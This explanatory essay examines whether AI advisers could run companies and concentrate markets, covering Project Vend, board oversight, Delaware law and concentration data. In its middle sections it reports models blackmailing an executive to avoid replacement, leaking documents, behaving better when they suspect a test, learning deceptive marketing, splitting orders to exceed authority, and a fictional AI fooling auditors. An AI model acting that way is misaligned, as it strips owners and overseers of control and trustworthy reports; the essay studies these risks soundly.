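Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that an AI running OpenAI much better than he does "clearly will happen someday". Csaszar and colleagues, who quote him, write that there is no AI chief executive yet. They point to simulations by Allen and McDonald (2026) in which language models made better strategic decisions than people, but such simulations have fixed rules and known payoffs. Anthropic tried putting an AI in charge of a real but very small business.

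In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* reproduces part of its instructions. Under them, the AI, called Claudius, owned a vending machine, had to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers on the office messaging system.

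Claudius, the AI that ran Anthropic's store, lost money. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* recounts that employees persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value. It also passed up a chance to make $85 when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. It gave in to customers who wanted discounts, but Anthropic reports that it refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

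In the second phase, Claudius got newer models and better tools, including customer-tracking software. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and expanded to New York and London, and weeks with losses became much rarer. Anthropic still describes a wide gap between a capable shopkeeper and a "completely robust" one. People could still manipulate Claudius, and it ran into legal problems.

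Anthropic kept changing the set-up, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from better tools. The customers were unusual too, since many were Anthropic employees who enjoyed trying to make Claudius misbehave. But a large company has suppliers, customers and competitors with much stronger reasons to fool its AI. A human manager would have caught Claudius's worst mistakes in seconds, so the same model might have been a useful adviser to a human shopkeeper even though it failed at running the shop itself.

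### Why strategy is harder to learn than coding

An AI that writes a program can test within seconds whether it works, so developers can train a model on a huge number of automatically graded attempts. But a company that buys a competitor may wait years to learn whether the purchase was a good idea. Even then, the result partly reflects interest rates, luck and how well the two companies merged, and nobody can see what would have happened without the purchase.

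If an adviser is right about big decisions 60% of the time, a board would have to follow about 200 of its recommendations to have an 80% chance of showing statistically that the adviser beats a coin toss. At four big decisions a year, that would take about 50 years. A board is therefore likely to judge an adviser by its reputation or its record on small decisions, and both are weak evidence of whether it can handle a merger.

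Competitors also react. If a shop cuts its prices, the result depends on whether the shop across the road does the same, perhaps on the advice of the same AI. Programming doesn't have this problem, because no competitor changes the task once the solution starts working. The Kickstarter forecasts avoided it too, because the forecasters could not affect the projects.

Some strategy scholars see a more basic obstacle than a lack of feedback. Felin and Zenger, whose argument Csaszar and colleagues set out, hold that innovative strategies come from new theories about how a market could work, and that data on past markets cannot supply those theories. If they are right, AI would rank ordinary proposals well but miss the unusual ones that make a company dominant. The Kickstarter results count against the idea that AI can only repeat what it has read, since the projects were new. They do not settle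 Felin and Zenger's claim, because a typical Kickstarter gadget is not a new kind of business.

Coding skill also seems to be a poor guide to strategic foresight. Across 19 models, Csaszar and colleagues found no significant link between a model's score on a coding test and its success with the Kickstarter projects. The only test with a significant link was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that require several steps of reasoning. The sample is small, but the result suggests that rapid progress in programming is not by itself a reason to expect equally rapid progress in business judgment.

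Forecasting is probably the closest thing to strategy that researchers can measure well. The questions concern an uncertain future, but many have answers within weeks or months, so researchers can score hundreds of them. Csaszar and colleagues cite work by Schoenegger and co-authors (2024) in which the combined forecasts of several language models rivalled those of elite human groups, an impressive result for models that are now old. But a chief executive also has to make plans work, which forecasting doesn't test. Whether an acquisition succeeds, for example, depends partly on what the buyer does afterwards.

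There may be ways around the shortage of feedback. Csaszar and colleagues suggest building realistic market simulations where AI could practise, much as robots learn in simulation before they move to the real world. But the simulated competitors would have to behave like real ones, including those with their own AI advisers.

An AI supplier could also learn from its customers. A company that makes four big decisions a year sees too few results to learn much, but a supplier advising 2,600 such companies would see about 200 decisions a week. It would still have to wait for the outcomes, and its clients would have to be willing to share them. If they were, the supplier could learn what makes a good merger long before any of its clients did, and keep that knowledge when a client left.

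## Why would leaders hand over decisions, and who would then be in charge?

A board is more likely to stop checking one type of decision after another than to vote in a single meeting to let software run the company. As the advice keeps proving right, checking it starts to look like a waste of time. If rivals have already stopped, a firm that keeps checking also loses business.

### How checks wear away

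Human review can become harmful as an AI adviser improves, even if the reviewers get no worse. In a hypothetical example, a manager catches half of an adviser's bad recommendations but mistakenly overrules 2% of its good ones. If the adviser gets 200 of 1,000 decisions wrong, the manager prevents 100 mistakes and causes 16. If a better adviser gets only 10 wrong, the same manager prevents 5 and causes about 20. Those 5 might include one that would have ruined the company, but a firm that counted mistakes without considering how serious they were would conclude that it should remove the manager.

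In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern describes how people handed over decisions in advanced chess, where they play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to look for blunders. Later, they left most of the work to the program and picked from the moves it suggested. From about 2007, human errors, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and people now mostly prepare opening moves. Chess players could see this change by counting their wins. A company that makes four big decisions a year cannot easily tell whether its directors still add anything, so it might stop checking the AI's advice too early or too late.

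Review also takes up a larger share of the total time as everything around it gets faster. Say a pricing decision takes nine days of analysis and one day of review. Skipping the review saves a tenth of the time, which hardly seems worth the risk. If an AI cuts the analysis to one hour, skipping the same review makes the firm 25 times as fast. Gwern's example is a trading firm where human oversight accounts for half the delay in each decision. Better software alone can never make that firm trade more than twice as fast. Gwern is therefore unsurprised that the trading firm Knight Capital suffered heavy losses, since a business with too little time to involve many people in its decisions will struggle to step in before losses mount.

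Trading is an extreme case, though. Competition authorities may take months to approve a merger, so a week of boardroom argument delays it very little.

People often stop checking a machine's advice before anyone tells them to. Gwern compares them to drivers who follow satellite navigation without thinking, and cites signs that work pressure was leading the Americans who oversee military drones to approve decisions without scrutiny. If managers in a company stopped checking, the formal sign-off procedure would still exist. To find out whether managers were really reviewing recommendations, an auditor would have to ask how often they reject one and whether they can explain the ones they accept.

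### From answering questions to acting

In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished an oracle, which only answers questions, from a genie, which carries out a command and waits for the next, and a sovereign, which pursues long-term objectives on its own. An adviser that only makes recommendations is an oracle. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom thought the three types were harder to rank by safety than they seem, even though an oracle sounds safest. An owner can misuse an oracle that works perfectly. He also thought each type could more or less do what the others do, so a company with a superintelligent oracle would have a system that could act but was restricted to answering questions.

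Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was more optimistic. In a proposal that Gwern quotes, he suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates the best route, displays it and leaves the driver to decide. To turn such a tool into an agent, a programmer would replace the step that displays the answer with one that carries it out. Karnofsky found this reassuring because programmers could choose not to do it. But an impatient company could also make the switch with very little work.

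Gwern replies that people want results, and that advice is only a substitute. An investor would rather have the money than an excellent tip about which share to hold for a few microseconds. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the best plan for reaching a goal uses every available resource well, and the AI is an unusually powerful one. If a company asks its adviser how to run its supply chain, the correct answer may be to let the adviser run it.

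Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that chooses what to study and how long to think learns more from the same data. That may well be right, but it has little bearing on whether boards would hand over decisions, since an adviser can choose its own searches and experiments without having the authority to sign a contract. The economic argument is more relevant here, though Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the change in some places.

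Advice differs little from action when people routinely follow it. When thousands of drivers follow Google Maps, its directions change the traffic. If a board accepts every one of its AI adviser's recommendations, the adviser is already making the decisions.

### Would an AI chief executive warn its board?

Critch and Christiano debated what happens next in the comments under Critch's Production Web story, in which automated companies drift away from human interests. Christiano could not see why the shareholders in the story do so badly. He argued that a company whose AI is aligned with its shareholders would also automate fully, trade with other automated companies and grow as fast as it could, but its shareholders would still get the proceeds. He asked why an aligned AI chief executive would not just explain the situation to the board. He also argued that if drinking water ran short, such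 an AI should work as hard at securing water as at building factories.

Critch answered that by then the board would have given up such conversations. At first the AI and the directors meet regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the AI to carry on without them. It might warn them that its decisions will then match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach a deal, and Critch cites competition law as one obstacle.

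Two rival firms deciding whether to keep their checks on AI face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each earns $10 million if both keep their checks, and $8 million if both drop them and make more mistakes. If only one drops them, it earns $13 million and its rival earns $5 million. Each firm does better by dropping its checks whatever the other does, so both drop them and earn $8 million instead of $10 million.

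Christiano disputed that Critch's AI was aligned. He called an AI that keeps its directors happy from one decision to the next, while moving further from what they really want, "a paradigm example of being misaligned". Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree. He pointed out that 0.9999 is very close to 1, but multiplied by itself a million times it is practically zero. Small departures from what people want could therefore add up, at least if nobody corrects them along the way. The purpose of the meetings was to correct them.

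They also disagreed about how much a company would lose by still caring about people. Christiano thought it would lose very little. He estimated that if the average person saves 99% of their income and someone else saves 95%, the second person's share of the world's wealth would fall by only about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the fall is nearer a third, which helps his case.) Critch replied that the danger comes early, when small advantages decide who leads. A business culture focused only on efficiency could make one country more productive, too gradually to alarm anyone, until a rival country felt forced to copy it. Christiano asked why people who only wanted power would gain it faster than people who cared about human welfare and invested just as much. Critch did not give an example that settled the matter.

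Another commenter expected governments to step in. By that commenter's figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced about two-fifths of the world's output, so a few governments could force companies to slow down if the governments' own aligned advisers warned of disaster. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would gradually lose control of their technology until humanity died out this century. He put the chance of a single actor taking over the world at no more than about 3%.

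Christiano is more convincing about harm. Critch's boards give up meetings to save time, but an AI can write a warning in seconds, and the company can keep working while the directors read it. If no warning comes, either the AI has failed to see the problem or it is misaligned in the ordinary sense. But Critch shows how sensible directors could all give up checks they would prefer to keep. If alignment then turned out worse than they expected, nobody would be checking for problems. How likely this is depends on how much work a proper check takes. Even under heavy competition, a company might keep a check that takes a few people two days, but not one that takes nearly as much work as training the AI did.

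The exchange only partly addresses the kind of firm that comes to dominate. The pressure Critch describes comes from close rivals, so a firm with a long lead could keep its checks without being overtaken. An AI that tells its board everything protects the shareholders, but not the people those shareholders might want to exploit.

### What company law allows

Company law limits delegation to some extent, though perhaps less than one would expect. Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, which applies to many large American companies, requires a board to manage the business or direct those who do. A company's founding document, the certificate of incorporation, can give the board's powers to someone else, but under section 141(a) the recipient must be a "person or persons". Armour and Eidenmüller (2020), in *Self-Driving Corporations?*, add that section 141(b) allows only human beings to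 be directors. On one reading of the law, however, a company can do without a board altogether, and the Cayman Islands do not require human directors at all. In 2014 a Hong Kong investment firm announced that it had appointed an algorithm called Vital to its board, but Vital legally had only observer status.

A human board can still get its opinions from an AI. Delaware's Section 141(e), which *AI In The C-Suite* (2026) quotes, protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, reports from officers and employees, or anyone else they reasonably believe is an expert and whom the company chose with reasonable care. An article on the legal website Mondaq argues that an AI is not a person who can exercise professional judgment or take legal responsibility, so directors have to rely on the people who use and validate it. California's law also lists the people on whom directors may rely,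 and an article on JD Supra, another legal website, raises the question of whether that list covers a report by an AI.

This may not be much of a barrier in practice. If a finance director presents an AI's forecast as her own report, the board can probably say it relied on an officer. The law then ensures that somebody has put her name to the forecast, but does much less to ensure that she could have spotted a mistake in it.

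Courts expect directors to do more than sign off on decisions. Under the Caremark duty, named after a 1996 Delaware ruling, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up systems that tell them how the business is doing and whether it is obeying the law. They must act on any warnings from those systems, and Delaware's Supreme Court has held that they cannot delegate this duty. For AI, the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) takes this to mean that directors must make a good-faith effort to validate and supervise a model and may not rely on it blindly, though they need not understand how it works inside.

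However, the standard is low. Armour and Eidenmüller explain that directors are liable only for failures bad enough to cast doubt on their good faith. It is also unclear how judges would apply the duty to AI. In *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis wrote in May 2026 that no Delaware court had yet decided a Caremark claim about AI.

Directors have stricter legal duties than their staff. *AI Judgment Rules* (2024) describes a legal requirement for board members to "own their decisions", and Langenbucher's *Ownership and Trust* (2025) assumes that the law treats a board's decisions differently from those of officers and employees. A company would therefore probably find it easier to automate its managers than its directors, and could end up with a human board at the top of a largely automated business.

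The law could also start to push directors towards AI. Möslein, in *Robots in the Boardroom*, considers how far the law should allow or require directors to rely on AI. If AI forecasts became clearly better than human ones, a director who ignored them might look careless.

Armour and Eidenmüller expect full automation to begin with subsidiaries that do one narrow job. A taxi firm might register each self-driving taxi as a separate company run by software. If a taxi injured someone and its company had no money, the victim would have no directors to sue, and limited liability would normally protect the parent firm. They think competition will eventually force companies to operate without human decision-makers if algorithms do the job better. They also expect countries to attract such companies with lax rules, so a strict law in Delaware might only send them elsewhere.

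### How AI systems have treated the companies they work for

A board that delegates decisions needs to know what its adviser will do when the adviser's goal conflicts with what the company wants. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gave 16 leading models from several developers access to email at fictional companies. In the best-known test, a model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In another test, models leaked confidential documents to a competitor whose plans fitted the goal they had been given. Telling the models not to do such things made them do so less often but did not stop them.

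Anthropic admitted that these tests were contrived. It put the affair and the threat side by side and left the models few other options, and it knew of no such behavior in real use. The 96% figure is therefore not the chance that a real adviser would blackmail a client.

The results give some reason to doubt that the models took the scenario for fiction. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7% of the runs where it wrote that it was in a test. If it were only playing a part, one would expect more blackmail when it thought the situation was fake, though what a model writes about its beliefs may be inaccurate. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will also look safer to its testers than it is.

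El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied a more ordinary pressure, competition for customers. They had two small open models write sales pitches, let simulated customers choose between the pitches, and trained the models on what won customers over. Sales rose by up to 6.3%, and deceptive marketing rose by 14%. When the models competed for votes instead, they gained 4.9% in vote share and produced 22.3% more disinformation. They did this even though they were instructed to be truthful.

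The customers and voters were language models, so the exact percentages mean little for real markets. The percentages are also relative, so if 10 in every 100 pitches misled customers before the training, a 14% rise would make it about 11. But the experiment did not depend on a far-fetched scenario, since the models became less honest by learning from sales. A supplier that trained its adviser on client satisfaction might get flattery in the same way, because a board knows at once whether it likes a recommendation but may wait years to learn whether it was right.

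A board that delegates only small decisions also needs an AI that respects the limits of its authority. Suppose an adviser may place orders of up to $10,000 without asking. If it splits a $50,000 order into five, it follows its instructions literally but makes a decision the board meant to keep for itself. A supplier that saw its model do this in internal tests would have good reason to hold the model back but a strong financial incentive to release it.

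### Serving the chief executive or using him

A chief executive could not use tests like these to find out whether a far more capable adviser was loyal to him. A loyal AI would do everything that OpenBrain's AI does for the chief executive in Kastner's story, but so would an AI that served him only until it no longer needed a powerful patron.

A good record therefore cannot show whether the adviser is loyal. Suppose the chief executive starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the adviser is using him. If a loyal adviser and a disloyal one would both give him excellent advice, then after 1,000 excellent recommendations he should still think the chance is 10%. The record does rule out an incompetent adviser, or one that would have acted against him by now. Unfortunately, a long run of success would also persuade most people to stop checking.

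A leader could ask to see each plan before the AI carries it out, but that helps only if the leader understands it. As *Superintelligence 15* notes, an AI has to leave out a great deal when it describes a complicated future, so a person will notice a subtle problem only if the AI points it out. An AI that has misunderstood its client's values will not know which problems to mention, and one with its own aims has a reason not to mention them.

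It would be more useful to look for situations where a loyal adviser and one with its own aims would behave differently. A loyal adviser should accept a smaller role, a second opinion from another supplier's AI, or its own replacement, while one with its own aims has something to lose. These trials are most useful early on, before systems become good at recognising them. Kastner's AI can detect when auditors are testing it, and can rearrange its own workings to fool the tools they use to look inside it.

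Control can also shift inside a company while the AI remains perfectly obedient. Kastner's chief executive quietly collects administrative permissions and has access to a version of the AI that never refuses a request and keeps no record of conversations. The oversight committee still votes, but when some members consider taking more power for themselves, the AI talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks.

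Directors of a real company could check whether they were still in charge by finding out who can change the adviser's instructions and by trying to run the business without it for a month. If the company could not cope, the directors would find it very hard to overrule the adviser, or whoever controlled it, even if they had the legal right to do so.

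## Has AI concentrated markets so far?

In the 2010s, American industries that invested more in AI became slightly more concentrated, but far too little to make any one firm dominant. Concentration had been rising for decades before companies used AI, so the trend alone cannot show that AI is responsible. The best evidence comes from before ChatGPT, when companies invested in AI mostly by hiring specialists.

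### How economists measure concentration

The simplest measure of market concentration is the top-four share, the percentage of an industry's sales that goes to its four largest firms. The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share, which gives large firms much more weight. It ranges from nearly zero, for a market with many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly.

Suppose the four largest firms in a market have 30%, 20%, 15% and 10% of sales, and five others have 5% each. The top-four share is 75% and the Herfindahl index is 900 + 400 + 225 + 100 + (5 × 25) = 1,750. In another market, one firm has 60% and eight others have 5% each. The top-four share is still 75%, but the index is 3,800. The index, or just the leader's share, is therefore better for identifying a single dominant firm.

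Neither measure shows why a market is concentrated. A supermarket chain might double its share by finding a cheaper way to stock its shelves, in which case its customers may pay less, or by buying every suitable site in town, in which case they will probably pay more. Economists have long disagreed about which kind of cause is more typical. Joe Bain, writing in the 1950s, and economists in his tradition saw concentration as a sign that newcomers cannot get in and that the remaining firms may collude. Harold Demsetz argued in 1973 that competition itself can cause concentration, by moving sales to the most efficient firms.

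High profits don't show whether a firm is efficient or has market power, because either can produce them. Efficiency can also lead to market power. In a standard model where firms sell identical goods and choose how much to produce, a firm's price divided by its marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit) equals η/(η − s). Here s is the firm's market share, and η is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%. If η is 2, a firm with 10% of the market charges about 5% more than its marginal cost, and a firm with 50% charges about 33% more. A company that won its customers through excellent AI advice could therefore end up with the same power to raise prices as one that bought out its rivals.

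### Concentration was rising before AI

*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) uses a government census of businesses to track 676 US industries between 1982 and 2012. The average industry became more concentrated in each of the six sectors studied.

| Sector | Average top-four share | Average rise every five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturing | 43.0% | 1.0 points |
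| Utilities and transport (from 1992) | 32.7% | 1.1 points |
| Finance (from 1992) | 28.2% | 1.8 points |
| Wholesale | 24.6% | 0.8 points |
| Retail | 22.1% | 2.3 points |
| Services | 13.6% | 0.8 points |

Over 30 years, the increase in retail adds up to about 14 percentage points.

Autor and colleagues attribute the trend mainly to "superstar firms", the most productive companies in each industry. When customers can compare prices more easily, or foreign competitors arrive, inefficient firms shrink or close and the superstars pick up their sales, so concentration rises as competition gets tougher. The industries that concentrated most also had faster growth in productivity and innovation, which fits this explanation. Trends were similar in Europe, where regulators had been more aggressive towards large firms, so weak enforcement in America is unlikely to be the main cause. But Autor and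 colleagues call their test of the rival explanations partial. A firm that grew through efficiency can also later use its size to keep others out.

Leading firms were also becoming more specialised. In 1982 the largest firm in an industry operated in 13 other industries on average, and by 2012 in fewer than 9. A company among the top four in one industry was in the top four of 0.37 others on average in 1982, and of 0.24 in 2012. Amazon, which is increasingly dominant in several industries, is an exception. Specialisation matters for the scenario because a firm that leads only one industry, such as tractors, has little power over the rest of the economy.

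Concentration was rising long before 1982. In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) used US tax statistics from 1918 to 2018 and found that, since the early 1930s, the largest 1% of corporations had increased their share of all corporate assets from 70% to 97%, and the largest 0.1% from 47% to 88%. Manufacturing and mining concentrated mostly before the 1970s, and services, retail and wholesale mostly afterwards.

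These percentages make the economy seem closer to the scenario than it is. The largest 0.1% of American corporations includes thousands of companies, and studies of only the 20 or so biggest tend to find weaker trends. Profit as a share of sales has not risen steadily with concentration either. It collapsed in the Great Depression, recovered in the 1940s, drifted down until the 1980s and has risen slightly since. Concentration has been rising for a century, which makes AI's influence hard to detect. AI use has grown since 2010 and concentration has probably risen, but concentration also rose in most earlier periods without AI. For its influence to be detectable, AI would have to speed up the trend or change which industries it affects.

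### National and local markets can move in opposite directions

Concentration can rise in a country as a whole while falling in every town. Suppose ten towns each have one bakery that sells all the town's bread. A national chain then opens in every town and takes half the sales. Each town goes from one bakery to two, so its Herfindahl index falls from 10,000 to 5,000. Nationally, the ten bakeries used to have 10% of sales each, for an index of 1,000. Now the chain has 50% and the bakeries have 5% each, so the national index rises to 2,750.

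Something similar seems to have happened in America. *Concentration in product markets* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces the abstract of a study of markets for particular products by Benkard, Yurukoglu and Zhang. They found that 42.2% of these markets were highly concentrated by the standard of the US merger guidelines, far more than earlier research had suggested. But concentration had been falling since 1994, both nationally and within 29 groups of states. It rose only when they combined products into broader sectors. They think efficient firms have been expanding into one another's home markets as this has become cheaper, much like the bakery chain.

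*The Myth of Declining Competition* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, adds that counting imports makes many industries look much less concentrated. It quotes the economists Shapiro and Yurukoglu, who say the usual concentration measures "are not informative regarding market power. Period." They have a good point about prices, since a shopper cares how many bakeries are in town, not in the country. But national size matters more for political influence. A national bakery chain can afford lobbyists that no single bakery could, even if it gives customers in every town more choice.

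### The dispute over markups

Markups, the amounts by which prices exceed marginal costs, measure market power more directly. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, estimated that the average US markup rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016, while the median stayed the same. Firms that already had high markups raised them further, and sales moved from low-markup firms to high-markup ones.

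Companies do not publish their marginal costs, so De Loecker and colleagues estimated the ratio of price to marginal cost indirectly. They divided a firm's sales by the direct cost of what it sold, then multiplied by the estimated percentage increase in output when the firm spends 1% more on those direct costs. If a firm sells $150 million of goods that cost it $100 million, and 1% more spending raises output by 0.85%, its price is 1.5 × 0.85 = 1.275 times its marginal cost, a markup of 27.5%.

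Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment also titled *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, reran the calculation and found that the original code left out 27% of the available observations, which the article had not mentioned. Most of the missing observations came from companies that did not list selling and administrative expenses separately, sometimes including Ford, Citigroup and UPS. With these restored, the average markup in 2016 was still similar, but the rise came mostly late and almost entirely from finance and insurance. Without those firms, the average markup rose only from just under 30% in the mid-1980s to about 35%.

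The markup figures for financial firms are doubtful. The database counts the interest a lender receives as sales, but usually doesn't count the interest the lender pays as a direct cost. By this method, the markup of the mortgage company Fannie Mae rose from 267% in 2011 to 2,130% in 2016, which can hardly reflect its real pricing power.

De Loecker and colleagues replied that outliers among drug companies had caused the new results. Benkard and colleagues then removed every drug company and got much the same answer. Their case seems stronger, though part of the original finding holds. Sales moved towards high-markup firms, and the highest markups rose, by about half as much as first reported. Within the average firm, however, markups fell. This fits the idea of superstar firms better than a general decline in competition.

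Economists still disagree about market power. De Loecker and Eeckhout, in *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, still conclude that markups have risen since 1980, largely because market shares have moved between firms. Baker and Scott Morton defend their earlier view that American market power has been growing for decades, citing several kinds of study with different weaknesses. Miller (2024), in *Industrial Organization and The Rise of Market Power*, reviewed long-run studies of individual industries and found that they point to technology as a major influence, but not to weak antitrust enforcement. There are fewer independent views in this debate than papers, because Miller and Yurukoglu both worked on the markup comment, and De Loecker and Eeckhout are reviewing a debate about their own estimates.

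### What happened to firms that invested in AI

To isolate AI's effect, researchers have to compare firms that invested in it with similar firms that did not. In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) measured this investment by counting firms' AI specialists. They identified from 180 million job advertisements which skills tend to appear alongside machine learning, language processing and computer vision. They then searched 535 million people's job histories for workers with those skills and matched them to listed US companies. The share of jobs requiring such skills grew more than sevenfold between 2010 and 2018.

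The main comparison covered 1,052 companies outside the technology sector. Firms whose share of AI workers grew one standard deviation more than average increased their sales by about 19.5% more over the eight years, or roughly 2% more a year. Their employment grew 18.1% more and their market value 22.3% more.

Babina and colleagues give two good reasons to doubt that AI hiring was linked to growth simply because successful firms had more money to spend on specialists. First, firms that hired AI workers had not been growing unusually fast beforehand, and their sales picked up only two or three years later. Second, some firms had long recruited from universities that happened to be strong in AI research, so they found specialists easier to hire once AI became commercially useful. The extra AI hiring that came from these ties also predicted faster growth. Babina and colleagues controlled for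 the universities' general strength in computer science and for ties to top-ten universities, but the firms might still have differed in other ways.

Large firms benefited more. Babina and colleagues divided the companies in each sector into thirds by number of employees. After adjusting for other differences, the same increase in AI workers was associated with about 20% more sales in the largest third, 18% in the middle third and no increase in the smallest. The gap between the top two thirds is small, and leaving out the largest 5% of firms barely changes the overall result. The scenario requires an advantage that keeps growing with size, but this looks more like a minimum size for profiting from AI.

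Firms that invested in AI grew, but their sales per worker and overall productivity did not improve, and their operating costs rose by about as much as their sales. Babina and colleagues think the growth came from new products, since these firms registered more trademarks and product patents. That explanation is less certain than the growth. When they used only the hiring that came from old university ties, the link with trademarks and patents was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis, and the link with changes in firms' product ranges was never significant.

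Industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated. Across 275 industries, one standard deviation more AI investment was associated with a gain of 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points in the top firm's market share and a rise of 120 to 180 points in the Herfindahl index of concentration. The lower figures are adjusted for differences in the industries' size and wages, and are only weakly significant. In census data that include private companies, AI investment was also associated with a larger share for the top four firms. Total sales and employment in these industries grew as well, so the leaders were not growing only at their rivals' expense. Babina and colleagues warn that these industries may have differed in other ways, so AI did not necessarily cause the concentration.

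Even if AI caused all of it, the effect was slow. A leader with 20% of its market that gained 2 points every eight years would need 120 years to reach 50%. The prediction software that specialists built in the 2010s did not put any firm on course for dominance, though a superintelligent adviser would presumably work faster.

Newer studies report different results for productivity. Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI, Productivity, Innovation*, examined 2,600 listed US companies with patents between 2011 and 2021. They estimate that AI raised productivity by 8.87% at firms that adopted it and lowered it by 0.7% at those that did not. Morse and Nain (2026) studied firms that build AI into their own innovations and found that output, profits and employment grew faster, through better processes as well as new products. The firms Acharya and colleagues studied were all inventive enough to hold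 patents, which may partly explain why they did better than the firms in Babina's study. If adopters are gaining while other firms slip back, that fits the early stage of the scenario, but almost any useful technology would have the same effect while only some firms had it.

Data that end in 2018 or 2021 cannot show how generative AI has affected market shares. In the 2010s, a company needed scarce specialists, and usually plenty of its own data, to get much out of AI. A small firm can now rent a capable model by the month. This may have reduced how large a firm must be to benefit from AI. That would help small firms catch up, unless large firms are better at using rented models.

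### What the data would show if the scenario had begun

If a firm were becoming dominant by adopting AI, its profit margin should rise along with its sales. That does not seem to have happened at the firms Babina and colleagues studied. The firm's costs would also fall faster than its prices, raising its markup. It would gain share in narrow product markets as well as in national totals, even after its rivals had adopted AI.

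The most revealing sign would probably be one company coming to lead several unrelated industries. Being efficient at retail does not normally make a firm good at insurance, which may be partly why leading companies became more specialised between 1982 and 2012. An adviser better than people at running any business would remove that obstacle. Leading firms are among the top four in an average of 0.24 other industries, and a rise towards 1 or 2 would be hard to explain as ordinary growth.

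If the AI supplier were the one profiting instead, its customers might use AI heavily and produce more but earn no more than before, because competition had forced them to cut prices and the supplier's fees had taken the rest. Flat profits among companies that use AI could therefore mean that the AI is not helping much or that someone else is collecting the gains. The supplier's profit margin would help show which.

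Official statistics might also miss a fast-moving firm. The US Economic Census takes place only every five years, and the tax authority stopped publishing its figures for individual sectors after 2013. The takeover in Kastner's story lasts about 18 months, so it could begin and end between two censuses. Listed companies publish accounts much more often, but a private AI company would not have to. Concentration figures also depend on knowing which businesses have the same owner. Tegmark's Omega team owned its companies in secret, so a statistician would have recorded many successful new competitors.

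## Which feedback loops could turn a lead into dominance?

A firm that keeps growing faster than its rivals will eventually have most of the market. Few firms manage this, because rivals copy whatever works. Four feedback loops could still keep a leader ahead: data from customers, reinvested profits, scale economies in AI, and easier coordination inside large firms. The customer-data loop is probably weaker than commonly believed. Scale economies are a more serious worry, but they mostly favour the companies that build AI over those that take its advice.

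### How long does a lead have to last?

Suppose a firm has 10% of a market and its sales grow by 20% a year, while its rivals' sales grow by 5%. Its progress is easiest to follow through the odds of market share, which are the firm's sales divided by everyone else's. The odds start at 10 to 90, or 1/9, and grow by the same factor every year:

odds after t years = 1/9 × (1.20/1.05)^t

The firm's share is the odds divided by one plus the odds. It reaches about 30% after ten years and 50% after about 16.

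Now suppose rivals copy the firm, so that the gap in growth rates halves every two years. The firm then gains only as much ground in total as it would in 2.9 years at its full initial advantage, and its share levels off near 14%. To reach half the market, it would need copying to be so slow that the gap took more than 11 years to halve. Alternatively, if the gap still halved every two years, the firm would have to start by growing about 125% a year.

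These growth rates are invented, but they show that a feedback loop can turn a lead into dominance only if it makes the firm hard to copy as well as quick to grow.

### Data from customers

Google Maps predicts traffic better when more drivers use it, and better predictions attract more drivers. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models this loop. In each period, an incumbent and an entrant compete on price for customers who take the better deal. Each firm's product has a basic value, plus an extra value that grows with the number of customers the firm has already served, up to some maximum. Whichever firm wins the first period wins all the later ones, because only that firm keeps learning.

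But the winner need not be the firm that starts with more data. What counts is the value of everything each firm would learn if it won from now on:

L = (1 − δ) × [f(N) + δf(N + 1) + δ²f(N + 2) + …]

Here f(N) is the extra value from data after N periods of sales, and δ is how much a firm values a dollar next period relative to a dollar now. The entrant wins if the sum of its basic value and its L is at least as high as the incumbent's.

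Suppose the incumbent has learned all it can, and its data adds $10 a year to what the product is worth to each customer. The entrant's data would add nothing for three years and then $14 a year. If δ is 0.9 and the basic products are equally good, the incumbent's L is $10 and the entrant's is 0.9³ × $14, or about $10.21. The entrant wins, although it has to charge much less than the incumbent until its product catches up. If the entrant's data took four years to add value, its L would fall to $9.19 and the incumbent would keep the market.

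The model assumes that both firms know all this in advance and can pay for the early losses. A real entrant would have to persuade investors to fund three bad years for a very small advantage, so real incumbents are probably safer than the model's. Still, Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge—and When It Can't* quotes Hagiu's view that executives are "usually wrong" to believe that customer data gives them an unbeatable edge.

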